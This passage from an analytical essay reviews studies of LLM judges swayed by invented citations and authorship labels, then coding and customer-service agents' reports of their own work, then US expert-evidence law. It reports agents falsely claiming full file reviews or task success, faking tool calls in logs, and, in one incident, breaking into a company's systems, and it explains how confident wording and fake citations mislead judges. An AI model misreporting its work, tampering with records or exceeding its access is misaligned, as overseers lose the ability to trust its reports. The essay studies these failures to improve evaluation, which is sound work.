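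Checking citations takes some care, even with a search tool. Naboulsi's automatic lookups agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because a missing entry may mean only that the database is incomplete.

### Invented citations inside answers

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced CALM, a framework that alters one aspect of a response and records whether the judge's verdict changes. To measure authority bias, they had a language model add an invented citation to one answer in each of 150 pairs. The judges' settings allowed some randomness, so the researchers also measured how often a verdict stayed the same when the answers were unchanged.

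| Judge | Same verdict after an invented citation | Same verdict on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2-72B | 77.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% |

The gap between the columns is a rough estimate of the citation's effect, which ranges from 24 points for ChatGPT to 1 point for GPT-4-Turbo. This estimate counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show how many verdicts moved towards the cited answer. Invented books and quotations changed more verdicts than invented web addresses did.

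Those judges are now out of date, but newer ones still have trouble. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judges pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions. In one set of 500 pairs, the wrong answer cited invented research. One cited a 2021 paper as evidence that phones die if they charge past 100%. In another set from the same benchmark, the wrong answer used emphatic phrases such as "indisputable fact". The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

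| Judge | Wrong answer cites invented research | Wrong answer sounds certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% |

With invented citations, Gemma did no better than chance. The citations may not have caused every error, because the researchers also rewrote the right answers to sound casual or hesitant and did not test unaltered pairs. But the right answers in the second set also sounded hesitant, and the judges still chose them more than 92% of the time, so ignorance of the facts is unlikely to explain most of the errors in the first set.

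Citations may do more damage than emphatic wording partly because "a 2021 paper documented this" would be real evidence if it were true, while "certainly" only repeats the author's opinion more forcefully. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that appeals unrelated to content also raised LLM judges' scores for wrong mathematics solutions, by up to about 8%.

### When a citation counts against a true claim

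The tests on wrong answers can't show how a citation affects judgments of a true statement. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, introduced AuthorityBench, which combines true and false claims with real and invented citations. It has 220,564 prompts, built from 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They ran all the prompts on three small open models and a sample of 15,000 on four other models.

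AuthorityBench tests how models answer, not how they judge. A model responds to a claim and its citation, and a separate model, Qwen3-8B, checks whether the response contains a hallucination, meaning plausible but false content. The table gives the share of responses with hallucinations.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, invented citation | False claim, no citation | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
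|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 43.8% | 39.9% | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 21.0% | Fewer errors |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 17.0% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 11.2% | More errors |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 40.6% | 21.5% | More errors |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 24.1% | 42.2% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 19.4% | Almost none |

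Invented citations increased errors on true claims in all seven models, by between about 3 and 23 points. Real citations increased them in six, by up to 15.6 points in GPT-5.4 mini. On false claims, invented citations reduced errors by 6.5 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.9 in Llama, and no model's errors rose by more than 4.6 points. Real citations reduced and increased errors on false claims in the same models as invented ones.

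Khurana and colleagues say that every model did worst on true claims with invented citations. But in their own figures, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more errors on false claims.

Citations made Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to accept true claims and less likely to be misled by false ones. The models seem to have become more suspicious of any claim that came with a citation. The researchers describe the results as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority, but simple deference to sources should have had the opposite effect.

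Mismatched citations may explain some of that suspicion. Half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, such as a medical journal cited for a point of law. DeepSeek misjudged 7.0% of legal claims with legal citations and 35.7% of those with citations from other fields. The general-knowledge claims had no academic sources of their own, so even their "real" citations came from the other three fields. Error rates on true claims with invented citations were highest for general-knowledge claims, reaching 77.9% for Llama.

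The marking may also have inflated some figures. Qwen3-8B received information about each source, so it may have marked a response as an error for repeating an invented citation, even if the response correctly accepted the claim. This could help explain why errors rose on both true and false claims in Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models, but it can't explain why errors on false claims fell in the other three.

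The standing of the journal hardly mattered. Invented papers in obscure journals had about the same effect as invented papers in leading ones.

An LLM judge that reacted like Claude Haiku 4.5 would sometimes reject a correct answer because of a strange citation. The judges in Yin and colleagues' test made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers that cited invented research. A judge could make both mistakes, depending on how well the citation fits the claim, but neither study tested this.

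### Expert, human, LLM, unknown

Several experiments keep the response the same and change only what the judge is told about it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Sentences after each pair gave a supposed author (an expert, a human, an LLM or an unknown source) or a supposed date (1950 or 2025) for each response. The researchers then swapped the labels, kept the responses in the same order, and asked the judges again.

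They describe the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change after the swap. Their calculation is slightly different:

verdict shift rate = share choosing response 1 when it has label A and response 2 has label B − share choosing response 1 when the labels are swapped

GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown", and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift rate of 18 points. Averaged over both label orders, which cancels out any habit of choosing the first answer, the answer labelled "expert" won 59% of the comparisons. If the label had no effect, it would have won 50%.

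Unlike the verdict switch rate in EMBER, this is a net figure, so it can understate how many verdicts changed.

Judges favoured text labelled as human-written over text labelled as LLM-written, and both over text whose author was labelled "unknown". This order held in all twelve comparisons among the three labels, across both judges and both kinds of text. Many of the differences were small. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, for example, the human and LLM labels differed by 4 points, a net change of four verdicts in 100. The expert label's place at the top is less certain because the researchers tested it only against "unknown", with GPT-4o on the everyday questions. It shifted verdicts by 18 points there, compared with 7 for the human label.

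In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six judges and more labels. The table shows their results for the short stories. The first three columns of figures are shifts in percentage points, and the last is the share of explanations that mentioned the author's education.

| Judge | Human over LLM | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Explanations that mentioned education |
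|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 | 5.5% |

Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had only small and inconsistent effects. The judges therefore mainly followed labels that a reader might take as a sign of quality.

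Newer models react to labels too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each judge rated sets of 20 story ingredients that models had picked from a common list, which kept writing style out of the test. The judges gave an average of 4.9 out of 7 when a set was labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when it was labelled "another language model". The actual source of a set made no significant difference to its score. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that swapping human and AI labels changed the literary choices of both human and AI evaluators.

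### Explanations that never mention the label

Marioriyad and colleagues also asked the judges to explain each verdict and measured the share of explanations that mentioned the label, called the cue acknowledgment rate. The rate was zero in *The Silent Judge*. In the larger study, it never exceeded 2% for labels that named a human, an LLM or an unknown source as the author.

An auditor who relied on the LLM judges' explanations in *The Silent Judge* would have missed the effect of the date labels. When GPT-4o compared the everyday answers, swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by 30 points, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts must have changed, but none of its explanations mentioned a date. The LLM judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. Similarly, the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment on the convicted officer cited the law and never mentioned sympathy.

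A low rate of mentioning the label is weaker evidence that a judge leaves out the label's influence when the label changes few verdicts, because the rate covers all explanations, including those for verdicts the label did not affect. If a label decides only 6 verdicts in 100, even a judge that always disclosed its influence might mention it in only 6% of explanations.

A label's appearance in an explanation also doesn't show that it affected the verdict. On the everyday questions, the author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3's explanations and 25% of Gemma's, yet Qwen3's verdicts shifted by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0. Someone auditing the judges by their explanations could therefore attribute a bias to Qwen3 and Gemma that hardly affected their choices, and miss one that did affect GPT-4o's.

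The test format may have made judges less likely to mention the labels, because the prompt asked them to choose a response first and then briefly explain why it was better. A judge that reasons before it decides might mention labels more often. In Ye and colleagues' examples, judges said they preferred answers because they had citations, so judges may be more likely to acknowledge the influence of a citation in the response than that of a label outside it.

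Asking a judge to review its own verdicts helps only a little. Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check its choices for authority bias, and it corrected 28 of 106 errors. In one case, its review identified the cited paper as fraudulent but still found no bias, on the grounds that the answer citing it addressed the question more directly. A more reliable audit would repeat the evaluation with the label swapped or the citation removed, and count the verdicts that change.

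### Labels from the evaluator and claims from the author

The experimenters supplied the labels in these experiments. Someone who sets up a comparison usually knows who wrote each response and has no reason to lie about it. A sensible judge could therefore trust the label but disregard a response's claim, made in its own favour, that its author is an expert. So these experiments do not directly show that judges are swayed by credentials inside a response.

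A credential that sways a judge when it appears in the evaluator's label will probably also have some effect when it appears in the response, for two reasons. A language model receives the evaluator's text and the response as one sequence, and it may not keep track of who wrote each part. Also, the invented citations that misled judges in the tests by Ye and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues were inside the responses. The effect could still be smaller when the credential comes from the response's author. A researcher could test this by putting the same credential in the evaluator's label for some judges and in the response for others.

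### The size of the effects

Figures from different studies have to be converted to a common scale before they can be compared. A shift rate of 18 points is equivalent to the favoured response getting 59% of the wins. On the same scale, a story with a human label got between about 54% and 73% of the wins, depending on the judge, and the largest effect, for an educated author, was 87%. Most of these judges date from 2024 or early 2025. The ten newer judges in Chae and colleagues' test raised their ratings by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale. That looks modest, but the test's design is too different from the earlier ones to show whether judges have improved.

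The invented citations in Yin and colleagues' test are more worrying than the labels, although they changed no more verdicts than the strongest labels did. The labels were tested on pairs of stories with no correct verdict, so a label could tip a close decision. Each pair in the citation test had a right answer that the judges could usually recognise, yet the judges chose the wrong answer 20 to 42 points more often when it cited invented research than when it merely sounded certain.

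Mock jurors in Cooper, Bennett and Sukel's experiment relied on an expert's credentials only when the testimony was hard to follow. GPT-4o's results partly fit that pattern. Labels for human authors affected its judgments of stories, where quality is a matter of taste, more than its judgments of factual answers, but its preference for recent dates was stronger on the factual answers.

### Where deference is reasonable

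A preference for recent factual answers can be reasonable. A judge that can't check the science has reason to prefer an explanation from 2025 to one from 1950, because the older one is more likely to be out of date. A short story's date is much weaker evidence of its quality, so Claude 3 Haiku's 71-point shift is harder to defend.

Deference to a person makes sense if that person is right often enough. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) measured the gains and losses from deference in 11 models. This was another test of answering rather than judging, with multiple-choice questions. The researchers added a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is B", and varied the person's expertise and whether the suggestion was right.

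A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of the questions in one medical set correctly without help. When a board-certified physician endorsed the right answer, accuracy rose by 38.1 points, and when the physician endorsed a wrong one, it fell by 35.6. If the physician is right with probability q, the expected change in accuracy is

38.1 × q − 35.6 × (1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is above about 48%. A real physician should do better than that on medical questions, so the model's deference would help on average. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. The small drop is also sensible, since students are less likely to know the answer.

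The calculation only works if a real physician looked at the question. A developer who wants a judge to take expertise into account can provide that information from records the graded model cannot edit, such as a log of which specialist reviewed which answer. To compare only the texts, the developer can leave out the names and dates.

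## Agents' reports of their own finished work

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a short report of what it did. A developer or an LLM judge may read little else before accepting the work. In 2026, several groups compared such reports with the agents' logs, and some also tested whether judges notice when the two don't match.

### Reviews that left files unread

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, which gives a coding agent a folder of files to review and asks for a one-page brief explaining what the review covered. The five jobs range from a security audit of 100 files to a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Every folder was small enough for the proprietary models to read in full.

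A program searched each log for lines that occur in only one of the files. A file counted as read if even one such line from it reached the agent. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the reports from those runs by what they disclosed, using a list of the unread files.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
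|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | |
| Left files unread and said so | 152 | 19.6% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Left files unread and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |

The last two groups make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, and Smyth and colleagues call both misleading. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. That was true, but it had never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file does not show an agent its contents. A judge that checked the sentence against the log would find it accurate and could still wrongly conclude that the agent had read every module.

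The rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence over many files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce false reports. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. To check the sorting, they had Opus 4.8 label every incomplete run eight times. It gave the same label each time in 91.1% of cases, which shows that the labels are consistent but not necessarily correct.

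### What "I read every file" is worth

If all 366 complete runs had claimed a full review, there would be 775 such claims, including the 409 false ones, and 47% would be true. The real share could be lower, because Smyth and colleagues did not classify what the complete runs said about their coverage.

The claim is still some evidence, with a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.528, or about 1.9. It raises the chance that the review is complete from 32%, before the judge reads the report, to at most 47%, so a judge that simply accepted the claim would be wrong more often than right.

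The same calculation gives zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never read from every file; 52% for Claude Opus 5; and 69% for Grok-4.6. Grok seldom falsely claimed a full review, but in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. A judge would do fairly well by trusting Grok's explicit claims, but not by taking its silence as a sign of full coverage.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to hand parts of the work to subagents (helper agents) or forbade it. Requiring helpers cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Even so, the claim of a full review became more reliable, mainly because more of the reviews were complete. By the same calculation as before, at most 55% of such claims were true without helpers and 81% with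 them.

False claims of full coverage also hid missed defects. Each folder contained one to four planted defects. Agents that read from every file missed 32.4% of them, while agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted to gaps missed the most, 76.8%, partly because admissions were common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. A grader that counted defects would therefore have given low marks to the reports that admitted gaps, and one that also rewarded claims of full coverage would have put those reports at a further disadvantage.

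Smyth and colleagues suspect that rewards of this sort teach agents to overclaim, but did not test this. After its o3 model made false claims, OpenAI had tried to correct the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for honestly admitting failure. Among the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models, 93.6% were misleading.

### Reports from real coding sessions

Reports in ordinary use are better than that, but far from reliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports, each from a different session in SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents working on public software projects. They compared the claims in each report with the agent's own records. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what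 they supported.

Most individual claims were sound, but the accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for their detectors imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in that test (21%) were unfaithful. Reports averaged nearly six claims each, so a judge that checks one or two and finds them true can easily accept a report that contains a false one.

Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. In the rest, it had misreported an observation, credited evidence to the wrong thing or given a faulty technical explanation. The set contains only problems that a user noticed, so subtler ones are probably more common than it suggests.

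Many of the false claims came with real evidence of something else:

- One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request that the user was waiting for had not changed.
- Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy". The health check was genuine, but it described the version that was running before the fix.
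- A third filtered the output of a code checker down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files, and reported "All clean". The line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

In the first case, a judge that searched the log for passing tests would find them, but they were not enough to establish whether the work was finished. The same was true of the 41 passing tests in the cleo job.

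Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a similar figure. Transluce, a research group, had Claude Opus 5 read 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and look for "overselling", meaning statements that would give a reasonable user too favourable an impression of the work. Claude found overselling in 34.7% of sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Both studies used the same collection, so their agreement is weak evidence about coding agents elsewhere. In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate was only 5.7%. The two sets of users probably gave their agents different work and instructions, and a single rate for "coding agents" would hide differences that large.

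### Judges that took the agent's word

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of judges on this kind of work. It compared 12 LLM judges with experts who had labelled 1,302 attempts by web agents at tasks such as shopping and filling in forms. When the judges marked an attempt as successful, none was right more than 70% of the time. Hand-written rules did better on that measure, at 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the real successes because they rejected correct answers that came in an unexpected form.

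The judges in that test are now old, but some of their mistakes are instructive. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the statement and passed the attempt. Another agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row and described it as the right product, and the judge agreed.

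Lù and colleagues also varied what a judge based on GPT-4o mini could see of the final page. Of the attempts it passed, 64.5% were real successes when it saw a screenshot and 60.7% when it saw nothing of the page. The judge evidently relied mostly on the agent's actions and reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) likewise found that judges favoured agents' stated reasoning over observable evidence.

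A judge that sees only the final message can also be too suspicious. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge saw a customer's goal and the support agent's last answer, but none of the steps in between. It had a false-alarm rate of 33.0%, despite an instruction in its prompt not to report a fault just because it could not verify a step.

### Customers told that the job was done

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* addresses the question more directly, because some of its judges read a conversation with the agent's own statements removed. It studies false success, where an agent says a task is done but the state of the system shows it is not.

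Advani collected 9,876 conversations from eight model families on tau2-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. A program grades each attempt by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one, so the agent's words do not affect the result. The agents failed in 1,730 of the conversations.

Search patterns then sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained wording such as "successfully", "has been" or "all set", and no wording such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only the second kind of wording. Messages with both kinds, or neither, were classed as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Human labels matched the patterns on 91.5% of a sample of 200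 that excluded the ambiguous cases.

The patterns are crude, since "your request has been denied" would match one of them, but the human check suggests that such errors are not common. The share of failures in which agents claimed success varied between models far more than any labelling error could explain. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in the failed conversations it tended to argue to itself that the action must have worked rather than check whether it had.

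### Taking the testimony away

Five judges had to separate about 95 false successes from about 105 real ones. In one condition, Advani deleted the agent's closing message. In another, he deleted everything the agent had said and left the customer's requests, the agent's commands and their results. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Judge | Full conversation | No closing message | No agent prose | Full conversation plus task specification |
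|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | Not tested |

Deleting the closing message helped four of the five judges and raised the average from 0.529 to 0.560. Deleting all the agent's prose helped three and hurt two, for an average of 0.545. With about 200 conversations, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so chance could account for most of these changes. Removing the agent's own account may help a little, but these judges still did badly without it.

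The exclusion was also not quite complete. If only the closing message was removed, a judge could still read any claims the agent had made earlier. Even removing all the agent's prose left in a simulated customer's later messages, which could reflect what the agent had told them.

Two other changes to the prompt did no better. A checklist of five things to verify left Sonnet 4.5 at 0.576, and telling it to go through the conversation turn by turn brought it to 0.590.

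Deleting the agent's closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640. Keeping the message and adding the full task specification raised it to 0.632, so the two changes helped Sonnet about equally. The specification also helped GPT-4o slightly and made no difference for Llama. Advani compares 0.640 with 0.632 and concludes that judges have enough information but fail to use it. However, the specification's effect should be measured against 0.576, because the judge still saw the closing message. Nobody tested the two changes together, which would have shown how well a judge does with a description of what should have happened and without the agent's own account.

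*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, on 931 attempts at Android phone tasks that people had labelled. Depending on the model and the method, judges agreed with the labels on 76% to 91% of attempts. When the judge had three screenshots, adding the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and left Qwen2.5-VL's at 84.0%. So excluding the agent's account would not have made these two judges more accurate either. The reasoning could still have misled them on some attempts, if it helped on at least as many others by explaining something the screenshots did not show.

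Judges that saw up to 48 screenshots were between 2.4 and 7.0 points more accurate than judges that saw only the last one. In both studies, the quality of the other evidence seems to matter more than whether the judge sees the agent's own report.

### How much a confident closing does

Advani attributes the judges' failures to confident closing language. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4.5 and Llama each rated from 0 to 1 how likely the agent was to have failed. Their ratings were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for conversations that ended with a claim of completion than for those ending with an admission of failure, whatever the actual outcome.

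Part of that gap is reasonable, because an admission against the agent's interest is stronger evidence than a boast. Advani tried to allow for this by removing the explicit wording of failure from the honest cases, and the gap hardly changed. But the conversations differed in other ways, such as what the agent had done before its last message.

A small rewriting test avoids that problem. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honest failures to report success confidently, and left the commands and results unchanged. On the 45 conversations that had originally contained an explicit admission, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed 11 verdicts (24%) and kept the other 34. This is the cleanest evidence that the wording itself affects a judge's verdict.

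Advani also found that the judges rated honest failures as more likely to have failed than false successes, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30 for separating the two groups. He calls this the opposite of the truth, but the result is less damaging to the judges than it sounds, because both groups had failed. A perfect judge would give every conversation in both groups the same score and get an AUROC of 0.5, and an uncertain judge has good reason to rate a confessed failure as more likely to have failed.

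The same objection applies to his second benchmark, AppWorld, where coding agents handle tasks such as payments and shopping lists, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. The agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. Advani reports that the judges' AUROC was no better than 0.54. But he had asked them whether the agent completed its task, and the right answer was no in every case, so even a perfect judge would have scored near 0.5.

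### Counting words instead

Advani also trained simple text classifiers based on how often words and pairs of words occur. They separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks that were not in their training data. A larger neural network did no better. The classifiers cost almost nothing to run, so if they are that much better than an LLM judge, developers should use them.

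The obvious objection is that the labels are circular. Advani picked out the false successes by the wording of their closing messages and then trained a classifier on the same messages. He gives three answers:

- Hiding the 30 most useful words and phrases from a classifier lowered its AUROC by only 0.001.
- A classifier that never saw the closing message scored 0.924, against 0.934 for one that saw nothing else. Both figures come from an easier test, in which the same tasks could appear in training.
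- On AppWorld, where the labels come from a database field and the classifier sees only the agent's commands, the AUROC was 0.95.

None of these fully answers the objection. A false success had to contain wording that claimed completion and none that admitted failure, but a real success could end with any wording. If the right outcome was to transfer the customer to a human, the agent would say so in its closing message, and a classifier could tell from that alone that the conversation was not a false success. Hiding 30 phrases leaves many others that give the same clue. A fairer test would apply the same wording rules to the real successes before training.

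The second answer has a different weakness, which is that a classifier could score well just by recognising conversations about phones. The phone company accounts for 44% of the real successes and only 15 of the 616 false ones. A classifier that used only this difference would get an AUROC of about 0.71 on the full collection, even without the closing message. When Advani trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse, this shortcut could not help, and the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. That is only slightly better than the best judge, although the change of vocabulary between the two businesses also puts the classifiers at a disadvantage.

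The 0.95 figure for AppWorld measures how well a classifier can tell failed runs that the agent called successes from failed runs that the agent called failures. The comparison includes no successful runs, so the classifier predicts only what an agent will say about a failure, which does not help a developer who needs to know whether the job failed.

The paper's practical comparison also needs correcting. Advani reports that if a developer reviews the most suspicious tenth of conversations, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. But 50% of the classifier's flags were right, compared with 58% of the judge's. These figures are consistent only if false successes made up about 7% of the conversations in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At the 45% rate, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of conversations can find no more than 22% of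 the false successes. The judge's 13% is therefore mediocre, and the figures don't support the claim that the classifier finds several times as many false successes.

The classifiers probably beat these five judges on familiar tasks, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Using them as a training reward would be risky, because a model could learn to avoid the phrases they detect without changing anything else about its work.

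### When the customer could check

False success made up 45% of failures at the airline and 47% at the shop, but only 3% at the phone company. In the first two, only the agent could change the records. At the phone company, the simulated customer could independently check whether the problem was fixed.

It makes sense that agents would claim fewer successes to someone who can contradict them. The labelling does not explain the difference. Another 18% of the phone company's failures were ambiguous, but counting all of them as false successes would bring the total to only 21%.

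But customers can check the agent's work in only one domain, and that domain also differs from the others in the work itself, since repairing a phone connection is a different job from changing a flight. The agent may simply have better information there because the customer can tell it that the phone still doesn't work, and the customer's ability to contradict it may have nothing to do with the result. Advani treats the pattern as a hypothesis. An experiment could settle it by giving agents the same tasks with a customer who can see the records and with one who can't.

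### A newer judge with the records

Advani's judges date from 2025 or earlier. Yang and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on the work reports from SWE-chat. They gave it each report with the log of the work that led up to it. When they simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them, and 79% of its flags were correct. When they gave it instructions based on their list of common errors, it found 87.0%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

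Only the guided version caught the claim, among others, that a list had "infinite scroll", when the user had to press a button to load more entries. The guided version also raised some needless alarms. For example, it flagged a report that installing a package had created a certain file, because nobody had checked that the file was there. The installation had succeeded, and it normally creates that file.

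These results are much better than Advani's, but the task was easier in one respect. Yang and colleagues left out claims that could not be settled from the log, so the judge always had the answer in its material, whereas on tau2-bench a judge had to work out what the final state should have been. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the annotations may share some of the detector's errors. It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement comes from the newer model.

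In this test the report was useful to the judge even where it was false, because it gave the judge specific statements to look up. Without it, the judge would have had to guess what to check. Excluding a report makes more sense when the judge has no records to check it against.

Judges' errors carry over into agents trained on their verdicts. Wang and colleagues trained a phone agent four times, using a different source of reward each time. With a program that checked the phone's actual state, the agent reached a success rate of 54.6% on the easier tasks. With LLM judges, it reached between 39.9% and 45.4%, and the rate was highest with the most accurate judge. Two of the judges were equally accurate overall, but one wrongly passed more failures, and the agent trained on its verdicts had a slightly lower peak success rate. That difference may not mean much, because the two agents were level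 on the full set of tasks by the end of training.

When a judge reads the log, agents also have a reason to tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Some of those agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A log that the agent can write to is another of the agent's own claims, unless something outside the agent's control confirms it, such as a signed record of each tool call.

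## Expert opinion that rests on the expert's word

A log can show whether an agent opened a file, but not whether the agent's conclusion follows from the file's contents. Courts have this difficulty with experts, who give opinions about events they did not see and use methods that jurors may not understand. US federal courts deal with it mainly through Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which the trial judge examines the basis of an opinion before the jury hears it.

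### What Rule 702 requires

The witness must first be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side offering the witness must then show the judge that four further things are more likely true than not:

- (a) The expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
- (b) The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
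- (c) The testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

An engineer might say that a ladder collapsed because of a faulty weld. She could fail part (b) if she saw only one blurred photograph of the break, and part (c) if she judges welds by a method that nobody has tested. If her method works for steel but the ladder was aluminium, the problem falls under part (d). Her degrees would not fix any of these faults.

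Parts (b) to (d) grew out of *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable. The Court suggested asking whether anyone had tested the theory, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often the method goes wrong, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Many courts had previously asked only the last question. In 1999 the Court extended this duty to testimony from experts who are not scientists, such as engineers.

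### The electrician's lung cancer

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the experts had real data, but their opinion went beyond them. Robert Joiner, an electrician in Georgia, had worked for years with transformers whose fluid sometimes contained PCBs, the industrial chemicals that also featured in Cooper, Bennett and Sukel's mock trial. He developed lung cancer at 37. He had smoked for about eight years and lung cancer ran in his family, but his experts said that PCBs had promoted the disease. They relied on experiments with mice and four studies of people.

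| Evidence | What it found | What separated it from the experts' opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on infant mice | Tumours after massive doses of PCBs | Joiner was an adult with much lower exposure and a different type of cancer |
| Workers at an Italian factory | More lung cancer deaths than expected | The researchers would not say that PCBs had caused them |
| Workers at an Illinois factory | Somewhat more lung cancer deaths than expected | The increase was not statistically significant |
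| Workers at a Norwegian cable company | A significant increase in lung cancer | The study concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs |
| People exposed to PCBs in Japan | A significant increase in lung cancer | They had also consumed toxic rice oil |

The trial judge excluded the opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. The Court wrote that nothing required a judge to admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the ipse dixit of the expert". *Ipse dixit* is Latin for "he himself said it". Joiner's side had defended the use of animal studies in general but had not explained how these experiments supported a conclusion about Joiner.

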